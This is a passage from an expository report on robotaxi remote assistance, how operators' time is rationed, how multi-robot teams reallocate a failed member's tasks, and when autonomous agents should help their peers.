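If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should go only when the chance that the bus is loading is below about 1%. The chance is still higher than that after one "No", so the car should keep waiting and ask someone else. A second "No" would reduce it to about 0.2% if the second agent judged independently, but two people looking at the same unclear picture might make the same mistake. Second opinions also add to the agents' workload, so a company would have to reserve them for questions where a wrong answer is dangerous.

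Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software after incidents with school buses. The NTSB is also looking into a case from 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

### What the companies disclose

In February 2026 Senator Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Without that figure, nobody outside a company can calculate the load on its remote operators or judge how close they are to a backlog.

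Waymo's published figures give only a rough upper limit on how much help its cars get from remote agents. Seventy agents on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars give more than 400,000 rides in that time, so agents can spend at most about 1.8 minutes on the average ride. If each question takes 20 seconds, that is enough for five questions per ride. The real number could be anywhere below that, and agents may spend much of their time waiting for requests.

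The companies were more forthcoming about network delays:

| Company | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 on average, 500 at worst |
| Waymo | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from the vehicle, 80 back to it |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figures |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. A stationary car can usually wait half a second safely. These figures exclude the time a car waits for a free agent, which mattered far more in the blackout.

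Waymo was the only company with agents overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and need only a local driving licence. Markey's office considers this a safety risk, since traffic rules differ between countries. The concern is reasonable, but the school bus case is poor evidence for it because the agent was in Michigan.

The companies replied that their vehicles can drive safely without remote assistance and would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicted with reality, even if the person giving it had seen outdated information. Markey's office cites the school bus case as a reason to doubt such assurances.

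Senator Markey's office says no federal standards govern remote assistance. Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, to investigate and is working on a bill, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. In July 2026 the regulator wrote to the companies about cars that drive through emergency scenes and obstruct ambulances.

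California went further in April 2026, when its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules that let it restrict where a driverless fleet operates and let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). In November the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. From 2028 the state will also fine robotaxi companies whose cars obstruct emergency vehicles, according to TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026). A company could avoid such fines by employing more agents or, more cheaply, by making its cars send fewer requests for help.

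### Rationing the operators' time

When there are more requests for help than operators, someone or something has to decide which to answer first. *Asking for Help through Adaptable Autonomy in Robotic Search and Rescue* (Kane, Velagapudi and Scerri, 2011) describes an early system for this. Each robot monitors its own progress and, when it gets stuck, chooses among several options, including asking for help. A "Call Center" alerts the operators to incoming requests. Operators don't have to watch every robot, but they still need a good order in which to answer the requests.

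Answering requests in order of arrival can be a poor choice. Suppose one agent has four requests. Three come from cars that take 20 seconds each to help and do 1 unit of harm for every minute they stand still. The fourth comes from a car blocking an ambulance, which takes a minute to help and does 30 units of harm a minute. The total harm is 62 units if the agent helps that car last and 35 if the agent helps it first. When harm grows steadily, the agent can minimize the total by dividing each car's harm per minute by the time it takes to help, then working from the highest result to the lowest. The harm counted for a car that blocks four others should include the harm from those four, so the system needs to track which cars are blocking others.

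Hoque, Chen and colleagues studied a similar problem in *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), where a few people supervise many robots that learn from their corrections. The system ranks the robots by how urgently they need help, based on whether a robot has broken a safety limit, how uncertain it is and how likely it is to fail, then assigns people to the robots at the top. The researchers judge a ranking by its "return on human effort", meaning how much the fleet achieves for the human time it uses. In simulations with 100 robots, their ranking scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives. The simulations didn't account for the harm a real vehicle can cause while it waits for help, such as blocking an ambulance.

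More recent work on single robots also suggests how to allocate scarce help. In the 2026 VLAConf experiment, expert help did much more good when it went to the least promising runs than to randomly chosen ones, though the researchers chose after seeing how every run ended. A dispatcher watching a whole fleet can compare many robots at once but can't know how their runs will end. Learned alerts like those of Jiang and colleagues (2026) could also reduce useless requests, if the policy took the operator's queue into account.

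A fleet can also have its vehicles ask for help less often when the queue is long. In Pathak and Krishna's example, a backlog that doubled the penalty for a question would lower the confidence level below which the system asks from 59% to 24%. With conformal prediction, the fleet's operator would have to relax the error target instead. In the CoFineLLM experiments of 2025, lowering the target success rate from 95% to 90% more than halved the number of questions, but it also doubled the rate of wrong plans that the guarantee allows, from 5% to 10%.

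Either way, the vehicles would rely more on their own judgement during an emergency, when conditions differ most from those in which that judgement was tested. It would be safer to have them ask for help less often only on questions the company can answer for the whole fleet, as Waymo now does for dark traffic lights, and to keep the agents free for the rest.

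## Robots taking over each other's tasks

When an operator is too busy or out of radio range, a stranded robot's teammates may still be able to do its work. Task reallocation means moving the tasks of a failed or overloaded team member to others. It can save a mission even if nobody can repair the broken robot, but the team first has to detect the problem.

### How a team learns that a member has failed

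Robots can take over a teammate's task most easily when the teammate reports its own fault, such as a jammed gripper. But a robot can report only the faults it detects, and a crash may disable its radio. *ALLIANCE* (Parker, 1998) therefore assumes that a failed robot may be unable to tell its teammates.

Teammates can also check a robot's results. If a robot keeps announcing that it is unloading a truck but no boxes arrive, something is wrong. This check is slow because even a healthy robot may take a while to show results.

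Robots can detect a teammate's failure sooner from missed messages. Each robot broadcasts at regular intervals, and the others treat it as failed once it has been silent for a fixed time, called the time-out. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes robots in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which teams of robots searched tunnels and caves. Each robot broadcast its position, current goal and other details once a second so that the team could share data and avoid pursuing the same goals. A team could also use these messages to notice that a member has gone silent.

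A robot that drives behind a wall of rock can lose every one of these messages for minutes, and the robots in the competition often left radio range. A ten-second time-out is therefore less safe than it would be if each message had an independent 30% chance of getting lost. In that case, a robot would miss five in a row from a given teammate about six times an hour, but ten in a row only about once in 67 hours. The team can't tell from silence alone whether a robot has failed or only lost radio contact.

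### Impatience and giving up

Prorok and colleagues credit Parker with the first solution to the problem that one robot's failure can spread through a team. In ALLIANCE, no robot assigns work to another. Each robot keeps a number for every task it can do, called its motivation, and starts the task when this number reaches a threshold. The number changes at each time step according to

m(t) = [m(t − 1) + r] × s × f × c × a.

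The rate r is the robot's "impatience". The other four factors are normally 1, and any of them can reset the motivation to 0:

- s is 0 if the robot's sensors show that the task doesn't need doing.
- f is 0 if the robot is busy with another task.
- c is 0 at the moment when the robot first hears that a particular teammate has started the task.
- a is 0 if the robot decides to give the task up, which Parker calls "acquiescence".

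A robot's motivation to take on a task rises slowly while a teammate reports working on it, and quickly if nobody is working on it, or if the teammate has stopped reporting or taken too long. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot acts when its motivation reaches 100, and that robot B's motivation rises by 25 a minute at the fast rate and 10 at the slow rate. B starts an unclaimed task after four minutes. If robot A claims the task immediately, B waits ten minutes before taking over. If A's messages stop after three minutes and the time-out is one minute, B's motivation is 40 at minute four, and B takes over the task 2.4 minutes later.

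Each teammate can reset B's motivation only once per task, because otherwise a robot that repeatedly failed and restarted could hold up the mission forever. A drawback of the factor f is that a busy robot builds up no impatience about other tasks, so if the whole team is occupied, a failed robot's work waits until another robot is free.

A robot gives up a task if it has tried for long enough and a teammate starts the same task. It may also give up if it has tried for a set time without finishing, even if no teammate has taken over, and look for something more productive to do. In Parker's example, a robot unloads boxes from a truck until its camera gets dirty. It doesn't detect the dirt and keeps trying to unload. Its partner, which carries the boxes onward, runs out of boxes, becomes impatient and starts unloading. The first robot then stops.

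Parker tested the method on three small wheeled robots called Green, Blue and Gold, which had to find two mock waste spills, move them to a collection point and report progress from time to time. When the experimenters stopped Green from finding the spills, Blue took over the search. Blue's side sensors had failed in earlier runs, so it searched with a less reliable method that didn't need them. In another run, the experimenters removed Blue while it was moving a spill. Gold, which had been making all the progress reports, took over the spill, and Green and Gold then interrupted their work to report. These runs show that the method works on real robots with real faults, but Parker didn't compare it with another method, so they don't show how much it improves performance.

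Parker also proves that if no robot fails, an ALLIANCE team eventually finishes its mission. If some robots fail, the only tasks left undone are ones that those robots were meant to do, or that depend on them. The proof assumes that every task has at least one robot capable of doing it, and that robots make some progress whenever they work for long enough and never create extra work. It sets no limit on how long the mission takes. ALLIANCE also assumes that robots don't lie about what they are doing.

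According to Parker, its main weakness is that it treats tasks as independent. For example, two cleaning robots that spill rubbish while emptying the bins should empty them before they clean the floor. Unless a designer specifies that order in advance, they may clean the floor twice.

### Auctioning a failed robot's tasks

An ALLIANCE robot takes over a task once it has waited long enough, even if a teammate could do it faster, whereas an auction compares the candidates first. The best-known auction design is the contract net, published by the computer scientist Reid Smith in 1980. One agent announces a task, others reply with bids, and the announcer awards the task to the best bidder. The winner may then announce parts of the task to other agents.

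Suppose robot A holds tasks 1 and 2 and falls silent. The remaining robots, B and C, bid the number of minutes each task would take them:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot B | 6 | 9 |
| Robot C | 8 | 4 |

The lowest bid wins, so B takes task 1 and C takes task 2. Together they use ten minutes of robot time and finish both tasks after six minutes. If they swapped tasks, they would use 17 minutes of robot time and finish after nine minutes.

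This works only if a record of the two tasks exists outside A. If A found task 2 itself and didn't report it, the task is lost when A fails. The announcer can also fail, which is a serious weakness if one robot or base station runs every auction.

Parker also objects that negotiation schemes usually assume that the winner will eventually do the job, or that an outside monitor will report any trouble. Real robots fail often, so a team needs some way to take a task back after awarding it. Parker concedes that ALLIANCE may lose efficiency by not negotiating in advance, and suggests that combining the two approaches could keep the advantages of both. In a simple version, the team would set a deadline for each task it awards and auction the task again if it isn't done by then.

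### Agreeing without an auctioneer

Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, remove the auctioneer. In their consensus-based bundle algorithm, every robot keeps its own record of the best bid it has heard for each task and who made it. The robots repeat two phases:

1. Each robot builds a list of tasks, called a bundle. It repeatedly adds the task that would raise its total score most, provided that its bid beats the best one on record. Its bid is the amount by which the task raises the score.
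2. Robots exchange records with the neighbours they can reach. A robot that finds it has been outbid drops that task, along with every task it added afterwards, because it calculated those later bids on the assumption that it would also do the dropped one.

In the example, suppose a task scores more the sooner a robot reaches it. B lists task 1 and then task 2, while C lists task 2 and then task 1. When they exchange records, each finds that the other has a better bid for its second choice, so B drops task 2 and C drops task 1. This is the same result as the auction, but neither robot had to act as auctioneer.

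Choi and colleagues prove that the robots settle on an assignment in which no two have the same task, and that its total score is at least half of the best possible. In an invented example where each robot can take only one task, robot B scores 10 for task 1 and 9 for task 2, while robot C scores 9 for task 1 and can't do task 2. B's bid of 10 wins task 1, which leaves C with nothing to do, so the total is 10 instead of the 18 they would have scored if B had taken task 2 and C task 1.

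The proof has three conditions. Every robot must be able to get messages to every other, through teammates if necessary. Adding a task to a robot's list must never make another task more valuable. Scores that fall the later a robot arrives meet this condition, because an extra stop can't get a robot to its next task sooner. Scores based on fuel may violate it, because a robot already on its way to the end of a tunnel can do a second task there with little extra fuel. The third condition is that the robots have the same accurate information. If their information differs, they still reach agreement, because they compare only bids, but the guarantee of half the best score no longer holds.

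The algorithm alone doesn't handle robot failures. If A made the best bids for tasks 1 and 2 before it failed, those bids stay on record and prevent B and C from taking either task. The remaining robots must erase A's bids after a time-out and then bid again.

*Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) builds on this design. Robots searching for victims bid mainly according to how close they are, with a penalty if they are the wrong type for a given victim. A robot that loses one victim to a teammate moves on to the next in its bundle. In one version, a robot runs the full bidding process only when it has no task. This should reduce negotiation, but a robot that is busy with one task may be slow to notice a more urgent one.

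### When the silent robot is still working

Now suppose that only A's radio had failed, and A went on with tasks 1 and 2 while B and C did the same work. If nobody finds out until the end, the team has wasted the ten minutes that B and C spent. A longer time-out would have made this less likely, but it would have delayed both tasks further if A had really been dead.

To see the trade-off, suppose that out of 100 silences, ten come from dead robots and 90 from radio gaps. The gaps last two minutes on average, and the chance that one lasts longer than T minutes is e^(−T/2). Assume also that each false takeover wastes the full ten minutes. This is pessimistic, because robots that hear from A again could stop early.

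| Time-out (minutes) | False takeovers | Robot time wasted (minutes) | Delay when A is dead (minutes, all ten cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 546 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 201 | 30 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 16 | 80 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 150 |

If a minute of delay is as bad as a minute of wasted robot time, eight minutes is the best of these four time-outs. If delay is ten times as bad, perhaps because the task is to reach an injured person, three minutes is better. If radio gaps lasted four minutes on average, 15 minutes would be better than eight when delay and wasted robot time are equally bad. A team that moves from an open field into a cave should therefore change its time-out, even if its robots are as reliable as before.

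Doing a task twice can cause harm as well as waste time. Two robots can safely search the same room, but two robots that each add the same chemical to a tank may ruin the contents. Parker's proof excludes such cases by assuming that robots never create extra work. A team could use a short time-out for tasks that are safe to repeat and a long one for the rest. While it waits, B could also drive to task 1 and look for A there, which takes some travel but may show whether A is still working.

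### Robots with different abilities

B and C could both do A's tasks, but in many teams only some robots can take over another's tasks, and it may be unclear which. *A Resilient and Energy-Aware Task Allocation Framework for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Notomista, Mayya and colleagues, 2021) separates three things that earlier methods often merged: a robot's features, such as a camera or propellers; the capabilities those features give it, such as flight; and the tasks that require those capabilities. Different sets of features may provide the same capability. For example, fixed wings and propellers both allow a robot to fly.

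Listing a robot's features separately from what it can do helps when a part breaks. If a sensor fails, the system deletes it from the list and checks whether the remaining features are still enough for the robot to navigate. If the system recorded only that the robot "can navigate", it would be unclear whether that was still true without the sensor. The system can also allow for conditions outside the robot. In Notomista and colleagues' example, strong winds stop flying robots from delivering goods, so the system gives the deliveries to ground robots.

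One method chooses the assignment that uses the least energy while giving every task enough robots with the right capabilities. Because this is hard to calculate, a central coordinator does it and sends each robot its priorities. Each robot then solves a much simpler problem to decide how to move. This saves computation, but the team can't easily replace the coordinator. In *Consensus-based Robust Decentralized Task Assignment for Heterogeneous Robot Networks*, Di Paola, Naso and Turchiano avoid a central coordinator by extending the bundle algorithm to teams of different kinds of robots. The robots first bid without considering how many tasks each can take on, then deal with overloaded robots in a second stage.

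The team can delete a feature only if it knows the feature has failed. If a wheel is slipping and no sensor detects it, the team can still compare the robot's progress with the expected progress. Notomista and colleagues also use the robots' performance during the task to adjust the allocation. In a simple invented rule, the team divides a robot's latest progress by the expected progress, then averages the result with the robot's previous ability value to get the new one. A robot that starts at 1.0 but advances 4 metres a minute instead of 10 drops to 0.7 after one measurement and 0.55 after two. If a teammate's ability is 0.6, the task moves after the second measurement, so one slow measurement isn't enough to trigger a handover.

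In L-ALLIANCE, Parker's extension of ALLIANCE, each robot records how long it and its teammates took over recent attempts at each task, and uses the average plus one standard deviation as the expected time. A robot lets a teammate attempt a task for about as long as it would need itself, and gives up its own task after the same time. It starts with the tasks it expects to do better than any teammate, longest first, and then helps with the others, shortest first.

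A team that judges robots by their measured progress can blame a robot for a problem it didn't cause. Parker assumes that if conditions change while one robot is monitoring another, the monitored robot caused the change. If a corridor floods and slows every robot in it, the team may keep replacing robots that work properly. A lowered score can also become permanent, because a robot that gets no more tasks can't show that it has recovered. Occasionally giving it an easy task would be a way to check with little effort.

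A team can also send information to a broken robot instead of reassigning its task. In *Resilient Monitoring in Heterogeneous Multi-robot Systems through Network Reconfiguration*, Ramachandran, Pierpaoli and colleagues (2020) consider robots that each track a set of moving targets. When one robot's camera fails, the team works out which radio links would let every robot track the targets using only its own sensors and those of its direct neighbours. The robots then move to positions where those links are possible. The researchers demonstrated this with wheeled robots that estimated the positions of a group of small drones. The method suits a robot that has lost a sensor but can still move and compute. It can't help a robot that has lost its radio, because it depends on links between neighbours.

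Another difficulty is deciding who may give work to whom. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026) treats ALLIANCE as an important predecessor because each robot controls its own actions, but adds explicit rules about which robots to trust and a controlled register of what each can do. Such rules matter more when the robots have different owners than they did in Parker's laboratory, where one designer programmed the whole team.

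### Finishing another robot's exploration

Team CSIRO Data61 combined several of these ideas for the Subterranean Challenge. The team was a partnership between the Australian research agency CSIRO, the company Emesent and Georgia Tech. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes the competition, in which robots had up to an hour to find objects such as backpacks, drills and heated dummies in an unfamiliar underground course. A team scored a point for each object it located to within 5 metres.

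Exploration constantly produces new tasks, because each unexplored branch of a tunnel is one. According to *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021), each CSIRO robot kept a list of tasks, called a bundle, and bid the amount that a new task would add to the list's total reward. A robot whose list was worth 50 points without the task and 62 with it would bid 12. It then broadcast its bid and its claim to the task. For a practice run in a cave, the team gave each unexplored opening one of three priorities according to its size.

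Robots that were out of contact could claim the same task without knowing it, so the team designed rules that let them compare their lists and agree on the state of every task when they met again. Robots can still duplicate work while they are apart, but the rules stop this once they are back in contact.

The robots carried small radio relays that they could drop to stay in contact for longer. The human supervisor could request a relay at a particular place, and Robinson and colleagues report that the robots then bid for the job as they did for any other, so that it went to the robot that was best placed and equipped. Robots also drove back towards the base from time to time to deliver their data. Because they exchanged data whenever they met, one robot could deliver another's findings along with its own.

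A robot could take over another's exploration only if it could locate the unfinished branch. All the CSIRO robots, on the ground and in the air, carried the same kind of mapping sensors. They exchanged mapping data, and each built its own map from everything it had received. If one robot had passed a junction and taken the left branch, another could later explore the right one. Recognising the same junction might have been much harder for robots with different sensors. However, using the same kind of sensor on every robot also leaves the team open to common-cause failures, for example from dust.

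Sharing protects only the data a robot has already passed on. If a robot falls down a shaft ten minutes after its last exchange, its teammates can continue from where it was at that exchange, but they lose the ten minutes of mapping since. A dropped relay can help even if it never saves a robot, because it shortens the time between exchanges.

The team tied for the highest score in the final and came second on a tie-break. This is good evidence that the whole system worked under difficult conditions. It is hard to tell from the result how much reallocation contributed, because the score also depended on the robots' sensors, their ability to move over rough ground and the supervisor who checked every reported object.

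### Moving or freeing a broken robot

When a robot breaks down in a narrow tunnel, taking over its tasks may not be enough, because its body can block the other robots. *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Coordination with Limited Sensing within Confined Environments* (2025) addresses this for robots that dig together in a confined space without communicating directly. Each robot senses contact and adjusts its behaviour according to how likely it is that it has bumped into a broken teammate. Working robots can then push the broken one aside together. In tests with real robots digging through a mass of pellets, the team recovered from failures faster this way. No robot needed a radio or a time-out, but a robot can use contact to learn only about teammates it can touch.

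Pushing a stuck robot aside clears the tunnel but doesn't return the robot to work. Freeing it might, but the attempt takes up the rescuer's time. Suppose robot B needs ten minutes to try to free robot A, succeeds 60% of the time and can go back to its own work if it fails. With M minutes of the mission left, B would contribute M minutes of work if it left A stuck. If B attempts the rescue, the two robots can be expected to contribute 1.6 × (M − 10) minutes in total, which is more only if M is greater than about 27. If B also gets stuck in half of the failed attempts, the threshold rises to 35 minutes. In that case, a rescue during a one-hour mission would be worth trying only in the first 25 minutes, unless A is blocking the route or carrying data that nobody else has.

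## When an agent should agree to help a peer

The rescue calculation compared the total work of two robots, which makes sense if both serve the same mission. But the rescuer uses its own time and battery and leaves its own tasks unfinished, and a robot with a different owner may have no reason to do that. Even in a team with a shared goal, a robot that accepts every request may get less done than one that sometimes refuses.

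### Willingness to ask and willingness to give

Frasheri, Cürüklü and Ekström, in *Analysis of Perceived Helpfulness in Adaptive Autonomous Agent Populations*, describe each agent's choices with two probabilities. Willingness to ask is the chance that it requests help with a task, and willingness to give is the chance that it accepts a peer's request. Both move up or down in small steps (0.05 in the simulations) depending on the agent's situation:

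| Situation | Willingness to ask | Willingness to give |
|---|---|---|
| Too little battery for the task | Always asks | Never helps |
| Lacks equipment, knowledge, abilities or tools for the task | Always asks | Falls |
| Surroundings become riskier | Rises | Falls |
| The other agent has been unhelpful | Falls | Falls |
| Completes more of its own tasks | Falls | Rises |
| Own task is going well, or the new task is worth switching to | Falls | Rises |

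Every factor except the battery has the same weight in an agent's willingness to give help. An agent whose willingness starts at 0.5 could therefore still accept with a probability of 0.55 when it has none of the equipment, knowledge, abilities or tools a task needs, if everything else is favourable. The agents broadcast which tasks they can do, which should prevent most such cases, but in a real robot a missing arm would need to lower willingness by more than one small step.

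In *Modelling and Control of the Collaborative Behavior of Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, Frasheri (2020) later applied the model to robots that track moving targets and to mobile sensor networks. She also combined it with a central mission planner, so that robots could solve local problems by helping each other and ask for a new plan less often.

### When helping leaves more work undone

In an earlier and simpler version of the model, agents have only a willingness to give help. Frasheri, Cürüklü and Ekström, in *Towards Collaborative Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, simulated groups of 10 and 30 agents in which some tasks depended on a peer's help. Without that help, an agent had a 30% chance of completing the task. An agent that agreed to help permanently abandoned whatever it was doing.

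When 10% of tasks depended on help, agents that never helped completed about 30% of those tasks, and willing agents completed noticeably more without dropping many others. This advantage disappeared as more tasks depended on help, and when all of them did, willing agents completed only about 30%. Requests were then so frequent that a helper often received a new one before finishing the last, and dropped the task it had just promised to do. An agent that finished its current task first would probably avoid much of this loss, though its help would arrive later.

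The agents did better when they adjusted their willingness to help based on their own results. An agent became less willing if it was leaving more than 70% of its tasks unfinished, and more willing if it was leaving less than 30% unfinished. When relatively few tasks depended on help, this raised the number completed, even if only one agent in the group adapted.

Frasheri, Trinh and colleagues added breakdowns in *Failure Analysis for Adaptive Autonomous Agents using Petri Nets*. Three simulated agents each generated 100 tasks and could lose power while working on them. The table compares agents that were moderately willing to interact and agents that were more willing both to ask for help and to give it.

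| Average time between power failures | Tasks dropped, moderate willingness | Tasks dropped, high willingness |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 284 | 295 |
| 50 | 188 | 208 |
| 80 | 138 | 168 |
| 100 | 118 | 137 |

Frasheri and colleagues conclude that more willing agents drop slightly more tasks, especially when individual agents fail more often. Their figures support the first claim better than the second. High willingness led to 11 more dropped tasks when failures were most frequent, but to 30 more when the average interval between failures was 80. The loss was worst with frequent failures only as a share of completed tasks, which fell from 16 to 5. The paper gives a single count for each setting, so differences of a dozen tasks could easily be due to chance.

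Willing agents lose tasks partly because an agent that takes over a peer's task can ask for help with it in turn. The task then passes from one agent to another without getting done. Agents also stop work while they wait for a reply, which probably gives their batteries more time to run out.

### Remembering who helped

An agent that always helps and rarely asks is easy to exploit. To prevent this, Frasheri, Cürüklü and Ekström let each agent remember how often each peer had accepted its requests. It also averages these rates to estimate how helpful the whole group is. When a request arrives, the agent applies three rules:

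- If the peer has usually been helpful, become more willing to help it, even if the rest of the group is selfish.
- If both the peer and the group have been unhelpful, reduce the chance of helping to about 10%.
- If the peer has been unhelpful but the group is helpful, lower the chance only slightly at first, and cut it sharply after three unhelpful encounters.

The last rule gives a selfish agent time to change, and also protects an agent that refused for a good reason.

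In the simulations, 20% of tasks needed help. Without these rules, one helpful agent among selfish ones spent most of its effort on others' dependent tasks, but with them it worked mostly on its own. One selfish agent in a helpful group of 10 completed fewer of its dependent tasks once its peers had learned to refuse. It did better in a version that let it become more helpful. When half the group was selfish, the helpful agents still completed more tasks on average than the selfish ones. But they sometimes asked selfish peers for help, so they did worse than in a mostly helpful group.

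Each result is an average of only three runs. A selfish agent also got away with refusing requests for longer in a group of 30, because each peer had to learn from its own experience. If each peer needs three refusals to learn, the selfish agent can refuse 27 times in a group of 10 before every peer has learned, and 87 times in a group of 30.

### When returning favours pays

Self-interested agents may help each other if each expects the favour back. Suppose two warehouse robots with different owners each need a favour whenever they meet. A favour takes the helper 2 minutes and saves the other robot 10. If both help, each gains 8 minutes per meeting. If one refuses while the other helps, the one that refused gains the full 10 minutes, but the other never helps it again.

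Let w be the chance, after each meeting, that they will meet again. The expected number of meetings is then 1/(1 − w), so helping every time is worth 8/(1 − w) minutes. This is more than 10 if w is greater than 0.2. In general, helping pays if

w > cost / benefit.

For example, at w = 0.5, helping is worth 16 minutes and refusing is worth 10. At w = 0.1, helping is worth only 8.9 minutes, so a self-interested robot should refuse.

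The condition fails for one-off meetings, such as when a delivery robot finds another company's robot stuck in a street it will never visit again. It also becomes stricter when robots can hide what they do. A robot could falsely claim that its battery is low to avoid helping, and its peer might be unable to tell. If the peer detects only one in four of these false excuses, the chance of meeting again must exceed 0.5 instead of 0.2.

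Unequal need is a problem even for robots that meet every day. Suppose exactly one of two robots needs help at each meeting, and that robot is A only one time in ten. If a favour saves the recipient 10 minutes and takes the helper 2, A's average gain per meeting is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 minutes, so A loses by taking part however often they meet. This is unfortunate because the favours still save far more time than they take. It also means the most reliable robots, which would often make the best helpers, have the least reason to help.

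Several arrangements can replace direct reciprocity:

- **Reputation.** If robots share their experiences, a refusal can cost a robot the help of peers it has never met. Three refusals might then be enough to warn all 30 agents in the simulation. This helps with one-off meetings, but only if the reports are honest, and it does little for a robot that seldom needs help.
- **Contracts.** If the robot in need pays the equivalent of 5 minutes, the helper gains 3 and the other robot gains 5, even if they never meet again or need help unequally. A contract also needs a penalty for breaking it. If one breach in four comes to light, a fine must be worth more than 8 minutes to outweigh the 2 minutes that a cheating helper saves.
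- **A common owner.** An owner of both robots gains whenever the benefit of a favour exceeds its cost, so it can simply program them to help in those cases. The cost must include the tasks that the helper abandons. In an auction, robots can include this cost in their bids.

Such arrangements are one subject of cooperative AI, a research programme that Allan Dafoe and colleagues set out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). The programme covers how people and machines can increase their joint welfare, including how they can understand each other's needs, communicate, make credible commitments and build institutions that support cooperation.

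### Sharing staff with an automated agent

People may return favours without calculating whether doing so benefits them. Chiou and Lee (2016), in *Cooperation in Human-Agent Systems to Support Resilience*, tested this with two neighbouring simulated hospitals. The participant assigned patients and staff to rooms in one, and an automated agent ran the other. Each hospital started with three nurses, two doctors and two surgeons for six rooms. Every patient needed a nurse, so neither hospital could fill all its rooms without borrowing nurses. Chiou and Lee told participants to treat as many patients as possible and showed them a joint score afterwards.

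Each trial lasted eight minutes. The participant and the agent were busy at opposite times, so both could gain by lending staff when they were quiet. Each participant worked with two versions of the agent. The cooperative version granted between 50% and 100% of requests, depending on how many patients it had waiting, and asked for staff only when the participant had them available. The less cooperative version granted between 0% and 50%, and asked whenever it needed staff.

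In the first experiment, 36 people had a quiet period followed by a busy one. Chiou (2016), in *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience*, her dissertation, gives the share of requests that each side granted, counting only requests for staff the other side had available:

| | Granted by the agent | Granted by the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative agent | 54% | 36% |
| Less cooperative agent | 28% | 23% |

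People were more generous to the more generous agent, though they did not fully match it. The two hospitals together also treated slightly more patients (p = 0.01). But the cooperative agent both gave more and asked more considerately, so the experiment can't show which made the difference.

In the second experiment, another 36 people had the busy period first. They were slow to ask for staff, and their requests peaked near the end of the busy period instead of halfway through it. Chiou suggests that they were absorbed in scheduling their own patients and had not yet seen the agent ask for staff, which might have served as an example. By the time they asked, patients had piled up, so they kept staff that the agent needed for its own busy period.

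The early rush had little effect on how people responded to requests, and they still shared more with the cooperative agent. This is probably because responding, unlike asking, doesn't take initiative. A request from the agent covered the participant's control panel until they dealt with it. Most of these requests also came after the participant's rush had ended. Designers therefore shouldn't assume that an overloaded person will ask for help when they need it.

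One remedy is to offer help without waiting for a request. In a later experiment with 50 people, Chiou let each side hand over staff unasked. The two sides handed over more staff than in the version with requests, and their joint scores were higher. This comparison is between separate groups of people, so it is less reliable than a single randomised experiment.

An agent may also be too generous. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly but not when acting selfishly or altruistically* studied agents based on language models. The "machine penalty" is people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with other people, and only the fair agents overcame it. The participants, mainly Chinese university students, played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating but both do worse if neither cooperates. They had a random partner each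 round, so they had little chance to return a particular agent's favours. Results from such a simple game may not carry over to a workplace.

### How well a group copes

Sharing staff helps one partner directly, but an agent can also help a whole group by taking less of a shared resource. In the simulated orchard described earlier, an agent that leaves the last apple on a tree gives up a meal so the tree can produce more for everyone. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used this orchard to test their measure of cooperative resilience, which compares a disrupted run with an undisturbed one.

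They calculate a score for each disruption and each measure of welfare, such as the number of apples or how equally the agents share them. If a group scores J₁ in one disruption and J₂ in the next, its combined score is

(J₁ + J₂)/2 × (1 + J₂ − J₁).

This rewards groups that improve with experience. A group that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.84, while one that goes from 0.8 to 0.6 scores 0.56. The reward is arguably too large, since 0.84 is higher than either of the scores it combines.

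The researchers combine the measures of welfare using the harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Three scores of 0.9 and one of 0.3 give 0.6, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.75. A group therefore can't easily make up for great inequality with a large supply of apples.

The 2024 experiments disrupted the orchard in two ways. In one, apples suddenly disappeared up to three times per run, and each apple had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of removal. In the other, two bots that harvested without restraint temporarily joined the group. The researchers compared agents trained by trial and error in the orchard with agents that used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023.

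The trained agents generally coped better with disappearing apples, perhaps because their training had included times when apples were scarce. The GPT-4 agents coped better with the greedy bots. They seemed to adjust their harvesting after the bots left, while the trained agents carried on as before. The comparison is rough because the GPT-4 agents took turns and the trained agents all moved at once.

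More disruption usually lowered the score, but with the mildest apple removal, the trained agents scored higher after three disruptions than after two. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues take this as a sign of adaptation, but the generous reward for improvement could also have produced it.

A follow-up study, *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025), compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents. A greedy bot was present throughout, and apples disappeared at intervals. Some groups could communicate, the people by voice and the GPT-4 agents in short written messages.

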